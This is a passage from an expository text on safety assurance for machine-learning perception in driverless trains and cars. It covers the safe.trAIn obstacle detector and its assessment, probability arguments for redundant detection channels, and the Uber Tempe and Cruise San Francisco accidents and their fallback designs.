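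*Schlussbericht Safe.trAIn*, Siemens Mobility's final report by Meller, Waschulzik and Weiß, describes a system that had to detect people on the track and objects large enough to endanger the train and its passengers. Under German rules, drivers must watch the line for "irregularities" and judge for themselves what counts as one. The engineers had to replace that judgement with numbers, such as the distance at which the system must detect an object of a given size and brightness.

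They also divided the area ahead into three zones. The system tracks an object in the outer *observation zone* but does not react to it. An object in the *warning zone*, closer to the train's path, makes the system prepare to act, and one in the *danger zone* triggers an immediate response. To apply these zones, the system has to find the track as well as the object, because on a curve a person straight ahead may be clear of the rails and a person well to the side may be on them.

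The project described the operational design domain in similar detail, covering weather, light, terrain and trackside equipment. Clear daylight might be inside the domain. In extreme weather or poor visibility, the train would have to slow down, get extra human supervision or end automatic operation. The project's scheme for classifying these conditions became a published German specification, DIN DKE SPEC 99004, in 2025.

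*safe.trAIn*, a Siemens conference presentation (Zeller, 2025), shows that the detector used a camera, lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses), satellite positioning and a digital map. Neural networks searched for people, large objects and the track, and a conventional program also searched for objects. Another program merged the results, tracked each object over time and determined whether it was an obstacle. Monitors checked the parts during operation. One detection path was meant to catch what another missed. For example, a person in dark clothes may barely show up in a camera image at dusk but still reflect a laser pulse.

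### From requirement to deployment

A detector like this needs a safety argument that connects a hazard for the train to evidence about a neural network. The University of York's *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) divides the work on each learned component into six stages. Developers build the argument alongside the component, starting from the whole system's existing safety requirements. The train examples in the table are hypothetical.

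| Stage | What the developers must establish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | The component's role and its share of the system's safety requirements | The train must brake for people on its track, and the network must find them in camera images |
| 2. Requirements | Measurable requirements for the network | Find 99 per cent of people before they are within 610 metres, by day |
| 3. Data | Data that suit those requirements | Include people who are crouching, lying down or dressed in dark clothes |
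| 4. Learning | A justified choice of network and training method | Tune the network without using the final test images |
| 5. Verification | Independent evidence that the trained network meets its requirements | Test it on railway lines absent from the training data |
| 6. Deployment | Evidence that it still works inside the train, and that the train can tolerate its errors | Run it on the train's own computer and cover the lens |

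Developers can return to earlier stages. If the tests in stage 5 show that the network misses people lying down, the developers may have to collect more images, train a different network or rewrite the requirement.

The method produces 34 pieces of safety evidence. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to a car's emergency braking system that detects pedestrians. Although that system has a very restricted operational design domain, Zeller and Schnitzer (2025) judge in *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* that the resulting argument is huge and that it is still unclear whether it is complete.

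AMLAS is not based on any particular weaknesses of a network, so the safe.trAIn partners added a list of 22 known ones, called "AI safety concerns", and set out to show that the design dealt with each. *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024) demonstrates the method on the track detector. One concern is inaccurate labels. If the people who marked the track in the training images drew it slightly too far to the left, the network would learn to look in the wrong place, and a test using labels with the same error would not reveal it. Engineers break the concern into smaller goals, set a requirement they can check for each, such as a maximum labelling error, and then collect the evidence.

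Setting the limit is the weak step. Zeller and Schnitzer acknowledge that it may be impossible to tell how much a given labelling error affects the train's safety, so experts have to use their judgement. A list of known weaknesses, like a list of failure modes, can also be incomplete, and they recommend extending it when a new application reveals others.

### What remained unproved

The project could not show that it had dealt with four of the 22 concerns. It trained and tested partly on synthetic images, but had no adequate way to show that the results would hold for real images. It lacked a method for finding rare, difficult cases within the operational design domain. It did not address uncertainty in the network's outputs, and it did not apply available methods for detecting when conditions in service had drifted from the training data. These are large gaps because an argument based on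 testing depends on all four.

TÜV Rheinland, one of the inspection companies, assessed the example safety case. Röhrig (2025), in *Partnerspezifischer Schlussbericht (gem. Nr 8.2 NKBF 98) Verbundprojekt safe.trAIn*, reports that in its first tests the detector did not perform well enough for its intended use, but gives no figures. He also found the safety case unconvincing in several places, including the choice of pass marks and the evidence that the tests were large and representative enough. The project had not checked the software tools used to build the networks, although a fault in one of them could affect the finished product.

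Meller and colleagues, engineers at Siemens, write that the architecture explicitly integrates dissimilar detection paths, with and without AI. Röhrig, however, writes that the project considered such paths but did not implement them, and that it was unclear whether combining the components improved the result. Both accounts can be correct if Meller and colleagues describe the design and Röhrig describes what the partners built. The safety case must rest on what they built, because a backup path that exists only in the design cannot detect obstacles.

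The partners also tried to show that the networks gave right answers for the right reasons. They used heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affected an answer, but Röhrig considers the interpretation of these maps highly subjective. Another technique tested whether a network had learned the ideas "vehicle on rail" and "person on rail". The two ideas received identical scores, which Zeller interprets as a sign that the network was responding to something the scenes had in common. If it was responding to the track, it might do worse with an obstacle that hides the track.

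The assessors added a section to the usual safety report, which they called "section 2½". It covered faults that the tests had found but the developers could not fix, often because retraining might introduce new ones. Röhrig still considers the general method promising if applied more thoroughly.

### Multiplying six channels

Redundancy can also make up for an imperfect detector. Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023), in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, calculated how often a driverless freight train with six detection channels would miss an obstacle. They limited the analysis to trains travelling at up to 120 km/h because they found no published failure probabilities for camera systems on faster trains.

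The channels form three modules. Each module has two cameras, one feeding a neural network and the other a conventional image-processing program. A module reports an obstacle if either of its channels does. The train brakes unless all three modules report a clear track, so it fails to brake for an obstacle only if all six channels miss it.

Gleirscher and colleagues assume that each channel misses 4 per cent of obstacles. If the two channels in a module fail independently, the module misses:

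0.04 × 0.04 = 0.0016

If the modules are independent too, all three miss the same obstacle with probability 0.0016³, or about 4 × 10⁻⁹. The train meets an obstacle or badly degraded images twice a day, so the hazard occurs at a rate of:

(2 / 24) × 0.0016³ = 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour

Their limit is 10⁻⁷ per hour, the figure they associate with SIL 3, so the design appears to be about 300 times better than necessary. They therefore conclude that it could already be certified with cameras alone.

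The result depends almost entirely on the modules missing obstacles independently. If one in a hundred of a module's misses has a cause that makes the other two modules miss as well, the rate rises to 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, 13 times the limit. To meet the limit, no more than about one miss in 1,300 could have such a shared cause.

Obstacles also differ in difficulty, as inputs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Suppose one obstacle in 20 is hard to see, such as a dark tree trunk in shadow, and each channel misses 40 per cent of these but only about 2 per cent of the others. Each channel still misses about 4 per cent of obstacles on average, but all six miss a hard obstacle with probability 0.4⁶, or about 0.004, even if they fail independently on it.

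| Assumption | Missed obstacles or degraded images per hour |
|---|---|
| One module, independent channels | 1.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Two modules, all independent | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Three modules, all independent | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Three modules, 1 per cent of misses shared | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Three modules, one obstacle in 20 hard to see | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| **Limit** | **10⁻⁷** |

(For a single module, the paper prints 6 × 10⁻⁵, but its own inputs give the figure in the first row. The slip does not affect its final result.)

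Gleirscher and colleagues propose a test of independence. They identify which pixels each of a module's two channels relied on, then use a standard statistical test to see whether the two patterns are related. If they are, the developers retrain or redesign the network. This could expose two channels that work in the same way, but it does not measure whether they fail together. One channel might detect a tree trunk by its outline and the other by its texture, and deep shadow would hide both. For independence between the three modules, Gleirscher and colleagues rely on different training and different software.

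Fog and snow can affect all the cameras at once. The paper accepts this as an unavoidable common cause of failure, but expects at least one channel to detect that its images are unusable and stop the train. That is reasonable for dense fog. Light fog is more dangerous because the images may still look usable even though a distant person is no longer visible in them.

The direct test would be to show all six channels the same obstacles and count joint misses. To demonstrate the limit with 95 per cent confidence, the engineers would need about 2.5 million independent scenes without a joint miss. One train meeting two obstacles a day would take 3,400 years to collect them. Simulation could supply them sooner, but the engineers would then face the same problem with synthetic images as safe.trAIn.

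### As good as signalling, or as good as a driver?

The redundancy a detector needs depends on the safety level it must reach. Signalling functions that keep trains apart must meet SIL 4, which allows fewer than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours. An obstacle detector also decides whether a train should brake, so there is a case for the same level. A blind spot in its neural network would affect every train in the fleet, not just one as a driver's lapse does. Röhrig argues that criteria from driver-assistance systems in cars cannot simply carry over to a detector that must replace the driver completely.

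The opposing argument is that no human driver comes near SIL 4, and that demanding it would keep a less safe arrangement in service. EU law partly supports this position. Regulation 402/2013 lets a company show that a risk is acceptable by following codes of practice, by estimating the risk explicitly or by comparing the new system with a similar one already accepted as safe. In *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, Tagiew and Balaji (2025) argue that a human driver can serve as the existing system in that comparison. They work at a German government research centre but do not speak for the regulator.

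A system with ordinary cameras is the easiest to compare with a human driver, because specialists accept cameras as similar to eyes. A system with different sensors must reach at least the same level of safety, but its maker has to show this in another way. Adding lidar could therefore make a detector harder to get approved, even if it also made the detector safer.

The safe.trAIn partners chose "overall as good as driver" as their target. They required the system to miss no more than 1 per cent of the obstacles it should detect, which they equate with SIL 2. Meller and colleagues cite a 1993 thesis that also put a driver's error probability at 1 per cent. They measure failures per obstacle rather than per hour because a regional train meets a dangerous obstacle less than once a year.

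If the regional train meets one obstacle a year, a 1 per cent miss rate means about 10⁻⁶ misses per hour. That is ten times the limit that Gleirscher and colleagues set for a freight train, even though the regional train carries passengers. SIL 4 would allow one miss in about 11,000 obstacles. Demonstrating the 1 per cent target with 95 per cent confidence would take about 300 varied, independent scenes without a miss, and demonstrating SIL 4 would take about 34,000.

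However, a driver who notices an obstacle may still be unable to avoid it. Tagiew and Balaji cite an estimate, from an analysis of accidents in one European region between 2022 and 2024, that drivers can avoid about 28 per cent of collisions in good visibility and 12 per cent in all conditions. The first figure is uncertain, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 16 to 40 per cent.

The distances at which drivers see things help explain these low figures. In one set of German field trials that Tagiew and Balaji summarise, drivers typically detected a person at 240 metres by day, or 400 metres if the person wore a safety jacket. At night, they detected a person at less than 60 metres, with or without the jacket. With the braking assumed earlier, a train travelling at 100 km/h whose driver saw someone at 240 metres would still be doing about 80 km/h when it reached them. To stop in time,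 the train could travel at no more than about 60 km/h by day and 28 km/h at night.

A useful detector can therefore fail the 1 per cent target, and a useless one can meet it. Suppose trains meet 100 obstacles and their drivers stop in time for 12. A detector that misses ten of the 100, but detects half of the rest early enough for the train to stop, would prevent 45 collisions. It would fail the target despite performing much better than the drivers. Another detector might meet the target by detecting 99 obstacles, but detect them all too late to prevent any collisions.

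Better data on drivers would help set a fairer target. Tagiew and Balaji published 711 measurements from two simulator studies, in which 43 qualified drivers sounded the horn when they saw a coloured cube near or on the track. The simulated trains ran at up to 160 km/h, and the cubes appeared about 800 metres ahead, in two sizes and two levels of contrast. The data give reaction times and distances but not the number of cubes that drivers missed, which is needed for a 1 per cent target. The drivers also knew that cubes would appear, whereas a driver in service may go months without seeing an obstacle.

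A human driver is a better benchmark for perception than SIL 4, provided the comparison counts collisions prevented and includes darkness and bad weather. SIL 4 still makes sense for the conventional software that carries an alarm to the brakes, and Gleirscher and colleagues assume it there. Even if the detector prevented more collisions overall than drivers do, the public would be unlikely to accept it if the ten obstacles it missed were people whom any driver would have seen.

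### The price of stopping

Designers cannot freely use braking as the fallback when a detector is in doubt. *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024) describes simulations in which a learned component looked for signals. Without additional checks on the detections, the train was safe in every run because it always stopped for a signal that was not there and never got far enough to detect a real one. With various checks, the share of safe runs fell to between 63 and 83 per cent in several versions.

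False alarms have to be extremely rare. A camera that takes ten pictures a second for ten hours a day takes 360,000 a day. One false alarm per million images would stop the train about once every three days, and a fleet of 100 such trains would make 36 needless stops a day. The six-channel design increases the number of needless stops because an alarm from any channel is enough to brake. Waiting for several images in a row to show an obstacle would reduce false alarms, but a train at 100 km/h travels another 28 metres for each extra second it waits.

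Stopping can also cause harm. Hard braking can throw standing passengers to the floor, and a stationary train blocks those behind it. If a train is stuck for a long time without power in summer heat, passengers may force the doors and climb down beside live rails or moving trains. In a tunnel fire, it is usually safer for a train to continue to the next station. At GoA 3 an attendant can calm passengers or lead them out, but at GoA 4 the control centre has to handle the situation remotely until help arrives.

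A safety case therefore has to cover what happens after the train stops. The control centre needs a way to inspect the track, perhaps through the train's cameras, and to let the train continue slowly if the alarm was false. The decision then depends on a person again, and after dozens of false alarms an operator may be too quick to dismiss a real one.

### What the rules allow

EN 50716, the European standard for railway software, rates artificial intelligence and machine learning "NR", for "not recommended", at every level from SIL 1 to SIL 4, in a table quoted by Röhrig. An annex explains that machine learning is still developing and that there is no generally accepted, proven way to verify it.

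A supplier may still use a network where it is "not recommended" if it justifies the choice for that particular application. Röhrig warns that the supplier would have to justify more than one entry in a table, because a network also fails to meet many of the standard's other requirements for activities and documents. The supplier could borrow measures from newer guidance, such as ISO/PAS 8800 for AI in road vehicles, but would have to show case by case that they were effective enough for the required SIL. EN 50129 still applies to the train system as a whole.

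Röhrig thinks EN 50716 has strengthened the industry's reservations about machine learning. safe.trAIn's results justify the standard's caution. In a summary published with the assessment, Röhrig and Walter (2025) conclude that the detector does not perform well enough for its intended use, and that the existing standards need additions to deal with the uncertainties of AI.

Practical trials have continued under narrower conditions. In AutomatedTrain, Siemens, Deutsche Bahn and their partners equipped two types of train for GoA 4 and planned to present the results at the InnoTrans trade fair in 2026. Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the German programme for digital railways, describes runs without passengers between sidings and the first or last station, at no more than 40 km/h. The signalling keeps other trains away, so the detector does not have to detect them.

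Global Railway Review reports that the project laid groundwork for standards and future approval. It quotes Marc Ludwig, head of rail infrastructure at Siemens Mobility, as saying the trial shows that fully automated driving in open rail systems "is feasible". The trial supports this claim for an empty train that can stop in about 110 metres, but a passenger train at 160 km/h would have to detect the same obstacle from nearly 14 times as far away.

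## Uber 2018 and Cruise 2023: when the fallback is missing or causes harm

Unlike a train, which can only brake when it detects an obstacle, a driverless car can also steer round it, pull over or hand control to a person. Its designers therefore need rules for choosing between these fallbacks. Two American accidents show how such rules can fail. In 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car's designers had left emergencies to a human operator, who was looking down. In 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and stopped. Its fallback was then to pull over, and it dragged her along the road as it did so.

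### Harm without a fault

Neither investigation found a broken sensor or computer that contributed to the accident. This matters because road vehicle standards treat faults separately from other causes of harm.

ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in cars, deals with faults, such as a computer that commands full braking for no reason. Engineers grade each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where it could cause harm, and how easily the driver or others could avoid that harm. These grades set the hazard's Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL). A hazard gets a lower level if most drivers could control it, but this reduction does not apply to a car without a driver.

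ISO 21448 covers the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, which concerns cars in which nothing has broken but the design is not good enough for the situation. A camera system that cannot see into low sun has a *functional insufficiency*, and a sunset on a westbound road is the *triggering condition* that turns it into a hazard. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are safe and whether the developers know about them.

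| | Safe | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A person uses a marked crossing in daylight, and the car detects them | A person crosses elsewhere at night, and the car may misjudge their path |
| Unknown | An odd vehicle that nobody considered appears, and the car copes | A situation that nobody considered arises, and the car does not cope |

Developers reduce known hazards by improving the design or restricting the operational design domain. They look for unknown hazards through analysis, simulation and test drives, so that they can reduce those in the same way. They can never show that no unknown hazards remain, so they have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable, which is difficult to support statistically.

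Neither standard covers neural networks in much detail. UL 4600, an American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision, requires a safety case for the whole vehicle. For learned components, the case must address questions including whether the training data cover the operational design domain and how the components behave on unfamiliar inputs. The standard does not set pass/fail criteria for performance or prescribe any technology.

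*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) applies to AI in series-production vehicles and focuses mainly on machine learning. It is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can publish faster than a full standard. It describes properties of an AI system that developers can use to argue that no unreasonable risk remains. Developers must derive safety requirements for the AI system, choose measurements and thresholds for them, justify the architecture and manage the data.

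| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Harm from faults | Second edition published in 2018 |
| ISO 21448 | Harm without faults | Published as a full standard in 2022 |
| UL 4600 | Safety case for a vehicle without a human driver | Third edition published in 2023 |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | First edition published in December 2024; due for revision since February 2026 |

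Only ISO 26262 existed when Uber was testing in Tempe.

### The last six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crossing. A Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own automated driving system was approaching at about 44 mph (71 km/h). The road was dry and lit by street lamps. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's data to reconstruct what followed. The table's last column lists the limit that might have helped at each point.

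| Seconds before impact | How the software interpreted her | Response | Missing limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | None | – |
| 5.2 | An unknown object, standing still | None | How far an unidentified object might move |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternately a vehicle and an unknown object | None | How long the car could drive on at full speed without a stable classification |
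| 2.6 to 2.5 | A bicycle, first standing still, then travelling along the next lane | None | How much a new label could change the predicted path |
| 1.5 | An unknown object, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer round it | How close the car could pass an object that might be moving |
| 1.2 | A bicycle, in the car's path | Suppressed braking for one second | How much harm the delay could do |
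| 0.2 | The same | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually | How fast the car could hit someone |
| 0.02 | – | The operator took the wheel | How long the operator could look away |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph and killed her. It had slowed slightly before the impact, but only for a right turn ahead on its route.

The sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but the software could not predict her path. It predicted an object's path partly from its earlier positions, but discarded those positions whenever it changed the object's classification. Each time it reclassified Herzberg, it therefore treated her as a new, stationary object. When a classification lasted long enough for a history to build up, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow that lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber's design did not account for people crossing the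 road outside a pedestrian crossing.

In SOTIF terms, people stepping into the road away from crossings were a known hazard, but Uber's software had no way to deal with them. Uber's training course for operators included such pedestrians, and operators told the NTSB that they encountered them routinely. Uber's cars had also driven that route about 50,000 times, which gave the company ample opportunity to learn about them.

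Even a crude limit would have helped. Uber capped its software's braking at 7 metres per second squared and let it increase by no more than 5 metres per second squared each second. By a rough calculation that ignores brake delay, the car needed about 42 metres to stop within those limits. It was still about 48 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact, when the software was predicting that the "bicycle" would stay in the next lane.

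### One second without brakes

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking beyond those limits. It then delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and waited for the operator to act. Uber introduced the delay because the system raised false alarms, and unnecessary hard braking can cause an accident.

After the pause, the software braked hard only if it could still avoid the collision within its braking limits. A car that needed to brake harder than those limits allowed at the start of the one-second pause would need to brake even harder at the end. The software would therefore never brake hard in a real emergency unless the object moved away or the operator stepped in. The design limited the harm from false alarms but not the harm from failing to respond to real ones.

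The car travelled about 19 metres in that second. If it had braked at 7 metres per second squared from the moment it recognised the danger, it would have hit Herzberg at about 17 mph. If only the pause had been removed, the impact speed would still have been about 35 mph, because the software also limited how quickly braking could increase. That limit makes sense for a comfortable ride, but it also applied in this emergency.

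The car already had an independent safeguard, Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians but switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the brakes had no way to resolve conflicting commands. Both are real engineering problems, but Uber removed a run-time monitor without fully replacing it.

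Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These results are probably somewhat optimistic, because Volvo assumed perfect sensors and had designed the pedestrian function for speeds up to 43 mph, slightly below the car's speed that night.

### An operator as the only fallback

With the Volvo system off and the software's own emergency braking suppressed, the operator was the only remaining protection. No alert sounded when the pause began, so the operator had to notice the danger independently, realise the car would not brake, and take over.

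The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The operator looked down towards the centre console for 34 per cent of the half-hour that the car was moving on public roads. The last glance began six seconds before the impact and ended about one second before it. In a later visibility test, a police officer driving the car at 5 mph could see a person at the roadside from 637 feet away, a distance the car would have covered in just under ten seconds at its speed on the night of the crash. The officer knew what to look for, but the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or reduce its severity.

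The NTSB gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors. The probable cause fairly describes the last few seconds, but the contributing factors are more useful for preventing the next accident, because people who watch a machine that nearly always works tend to stop watching. If every emergency that starts while the operator is looking down goes unhandled, an operator who looks down a third of the time reduces the number of collisions by a factor of only about three. By comparison, the backup in the taxiing example failed once in 10,000 times.

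In the 11 months to February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones, although it checked the videos infrequently and usually only after a complaint. Fortune (2019) reported that, less than five months before the accident, Uber had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one, which removed the colleague who might have noticed the phone.

After the accident, Uber changed its software to keep an object's history when its label changed, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when it could not avoid a collision. It also made Volvo's braking available while its own system was driving. According to Fortune, Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have identified Herzberg and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. The engineers already knew this case, so the result is weak evidence of how the software would respond to other pedestrians.

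### The first impact in San Francisco

The Cruise taxi had no operator on board to act as a fallback. On the evening of 2 October 2023, it was waiting at a red light in San Francisco next to a Nissan with a human driver. The lights changed, and a woman began to cross on the far side of the junction against the pedestrian signal. She walked across the taxi's lane and stopped in front of the Nissan, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her at about 22 mph and threw her in front of the taxi. The Nissan's driver fled.

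Cruise (2024) published two reviews it had commissioned, a legal one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and a technical one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. According to Exponent's timeline, the Nissan struck the woman 2.9 seconds before the taxi did, and she landed in the taxi's lane 0.78 seconds before the taxi hit her. The taxi began braking only in the last quarter of a second and was still travelling at 18.6 mph on impact.

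Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. It allowed two to three seconds for a driver to react to an unexpected hazard at night and just over one second to brake, more time than was available. It also said the taxi might not have been able to avoid her even if it had reacted to the Nissan's collision. That is hard to reconcile with its own calculation that braking as late as 0.78 seconds before impact, more than two seconds after the Nissan hit her, could have prevented contact.

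Koopman (2024), an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who led the drafting of UL 4600, is more critical of the taxi in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. He notes that it accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while the woman was crossing its lane, because a learned component predicted that she would be gone by the time the taxi arrived. The prediction was right, but the extra speed left less time to deal with a surprise. The software had also predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan that were consistent with a collision, but it checked only for collisions involving the taxi. Koopman seems right that a computer with a continuous view in all directions should do better than a surprised driver, but most of the blame for the first impact lies with the Nissan's driver.

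### How leaving the lane became the hazard

The taxi stopped 1.78 seconds after hitting the woman, with her underneath. About a twentieth of a second later, it set off again to pull over, reached 7.7 mph and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres).

The rule behind this movement usually makes sense. A car with a failing sensor or a dented door endangers others if it stops in moving traffic, so it should get out of the way if it can. Cruise designed the manoeuvre to take its cars to a "minimal risk condition" away from active traffic. Koopman notes that the term overstates what is required. The industry definition requires only a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash, even if the risk is not the lowest available.

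Cruise's engineers had foreseen that pulling over would sometimes be wrong. After a collision, their software chose a response based on what the car had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. After a frontal impact with a person, the car was supposed to stay where it was. The software treated a side impact as less serious and responded with an "outermost lane stop", moving the car to the edge of the road.

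To decide where the impact had occurred, the software looked up the last tracked position of the object. But it had been losing track of the woman since the Nissan struck her. She was lying so close to the front of the taxi that the bodywork hid all of her from the lidar except a raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The software therefore placed her at the side of the car and chose to pull over.

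This was a common-cause failure, because the poor tracking that delayed the braking also gave the fallback wrong information. A car is especially likely to need its fallback after its perception has failed, so a fallback that relies on the same perception may fail too.

A second error, in the taxi's map, had to coincide with the first. The taxi had stopped in the outermost lane, so it had no need to move, but the map mislabelled the edge of that lane and the software rejected the position. With a correct map, the taxi would apparently have stayed put despite misreading the collision. In an inner lane, the misreading alone would have been enough to make it move.

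No part of the fallback detected the woman. A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software did not classify or track them. Her body resisted the car's motion, and a wheel began to spin. About two seconds later, the difference between the wheel speeds triggered a check for mechanical trouble, and the car came to rest three seconds after that. Cruise's chief executive reportedly said that the car would otherwise have kept driving for up to 100 feet while it looked for a place to stop. A monitor that Cruise had designed for another purpose therefore limited the dragging to 20 feet.

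Remote assistants in Arizona connected to the taxi within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already moving. If it had waited for them, it would not have dragged the pedestrian. Exponent accepts that an alert human driver would have known that something had happened and would not have driven on without investigating.

According to Koopman, Cruise staff described tracking a pedestrian through such a sequence as an "insane hypothetical". The sequence was unusual, and no reasonable list would have included it. But engineers can identify "the car moves while someone is underneath it" as a hazard without foreseeing the Nissan or any other way a person might get there, just as the makers of the windshear system could list false alerts without knowing every fault that might cause one.

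### What the recall repaired

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covered all 950 copies of its driverless software. Cruise changed the part that detects collisions and said that a taxi with the new version would have remained stationary on 2 October. As with Uber's claim, this shows only that the repair works in the accident that prompted it. Cruise did not say in the report whether the software still based its response on the tracked position of an object it might have lost.

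Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. A fleet of 950 cars, each driving 100 miles a day, would cover 10 million miles in 15 weeks and 100 million in just under three years. When engineers asked on 3 October whether to ground the fleet, the chief executive called the accident an "edge case" and kept the cars running.

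Cruise also failed to explain the second movement to regulators. Its staff tried to show them the full video, but poor internet connections interrupted several showings, and the staff did not mention the dragging. The omission mattered for safety as well as trust, because a regulator who knows only about the first impact will study how the car avoids pedestrians and overlook how it behaves after hitting one. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October.

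The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, closed its investigation in January 2025. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) gives the recall as one reason and notes that Cruise had gone out of business by then.

### The harm done by stopping

Cruise's own history is the best argument against having a driverless car stop and stay where it is whenever it is in doubt. Before the accident, its cars had repeatedly blocked streets and obstructed emergency crews, and in August 2023 a long line of them came to a standstill in one San Francisco neighbourhood. Koopman suggests that criticism of these incidents may have encouraged the company to make its cars clear the road quickly. This is a plausible guess, and if it is right, reducing one hazard made another worse.

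Sudden stops also cause collisions. In the 18 months before the Tempe accident, Uber recorded 37 crashes and incidents in autonomous mode. In 25 of them, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. Uber's figures do not show how many of these crashes followed unexpected braking, and human drivers also rear-end each other. But regulators had direct evidence about Cruise. *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024) records a recall of 1,194 Cruise vehicles that could brake without warning when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind. NHTSA closed a separate investigation of the problem after Cruise presented data showing that its updated software braked hard less often.

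Even a normal stop at the kerb carries some risk. NHTSA (2026) describes an automated car that had pulled up to let a passenger out. The passenger opened a rear door as an SUV was passing, and the SUV hit the door.

This evidence shows that stopping can be dangerous, but not that a car should move immediately after hitting someone. Doubts about the road ahead arise constantly, so a car that stops for all of them will block traffic every day. Collisions are much rarer. Of the 2,759 reports Cruise gave NHTSA about conflicts with pedestrians and behaviour after collisions, only 34, including any duplicates, involved a crash. Waiting a minute or two after each crash would have added little to the traffic jams.

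### A hazard analysis for the fallback

Because the safe state depends on the situation, designers have to analyse each fallback as they would any other function that can cause harm. Cruise had a scale of five "degraded states" for faults in the car. The car pulled over for a moderate fault and stopped in its lane for the most serious. The scale ranked what the car could still do. That is necessary but not sufficient, because even a fully working car must not move if someone is underneath it.

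The four headings of Leveson's method, applied earlier to MCAS, also work for a fallback. The table uses them to compare the two commands Cruise's software had to choose between.

| How the command can be unsafe | "Pull over" | "Stay where you are" |
|---|---|---|
| Absent when needed | The car blocks a fire engine | The car moves with a person underneath |
| Given when it creates a hazard | A person is underneath the car | The car is on a level crossing |
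| Given too early or too late | The car moves before a remote assistant has looked at the cameras | The car stops too suddenly for a cyclist behind |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The car searches for a space for 100 feet | The car stays after a fire crew needs it to move |

Each entry suggests a limit on the car's behaviour. Koopman proposes that a car should not move after a collision until it has located every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone who might be underneath. If its sensors cannot do this, the car should wait for a remote assistant. Designers could add a sensor under the car that does not depend on the main tracking system, and require the car to stop and check again after a metre or two.

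These limits make the fallback depend on a person again, but under much better conditions than in Tempe. The car is stationary, and the assistant has more than a second to answer a specific question. The assistant and the organisation behind them can still make mistakes. In San Francisco, the assistants saw and heard the collision, but Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise called the emergency services. A bystander called them two minutes after the impact. The connection can also fail, and the car must then either wait or move without help. On a level crossing, there may be only seconds to decide.

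## Waymo, 2025 and 2026: failures found after deployment

Uber and Cruise each became known for a single accident. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has a longer record that is harder to judge. Its cars appear to crash much less often than human drivers. But in 2025 and 2026 they repeatedly made mistakes its engineers had not predicted, such as passing stopped school buses and driving into closed freeway lanes.

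### The argument before each release

Waymo published its approach to building a safety case in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023). The case's top-level claim is that the car poses no unreasonable risk. Engineers look for hazards in three layers. Architectural hazards come from the equipment, such as a sensor that stops working. Behavioural hazards come from how a fully working car drives. In-service hazards come from running a taxi business, such as a passenger leaving a door open.

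Before a release, engineers use simulation, closed-course tests and supervised driving to predict how the new software will perform, and managers use that prediction to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. After the release, the company compares the prediction with what happens on the road, so its confidence should grow as the cars drive more miles.

One test compares the software with a model of a sober driver who never looks away from the danger. Waymo reported in 2022 that in reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided 75 per cent of the collisions and the model avoided 62.5 per cent. The comparison is demanding, but every scenario began with a human driver's mistake, and a database of human crashes is unlikely to include a failure like seven cars making the same wrong turn through the same row of cones.

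### What the mileage can show

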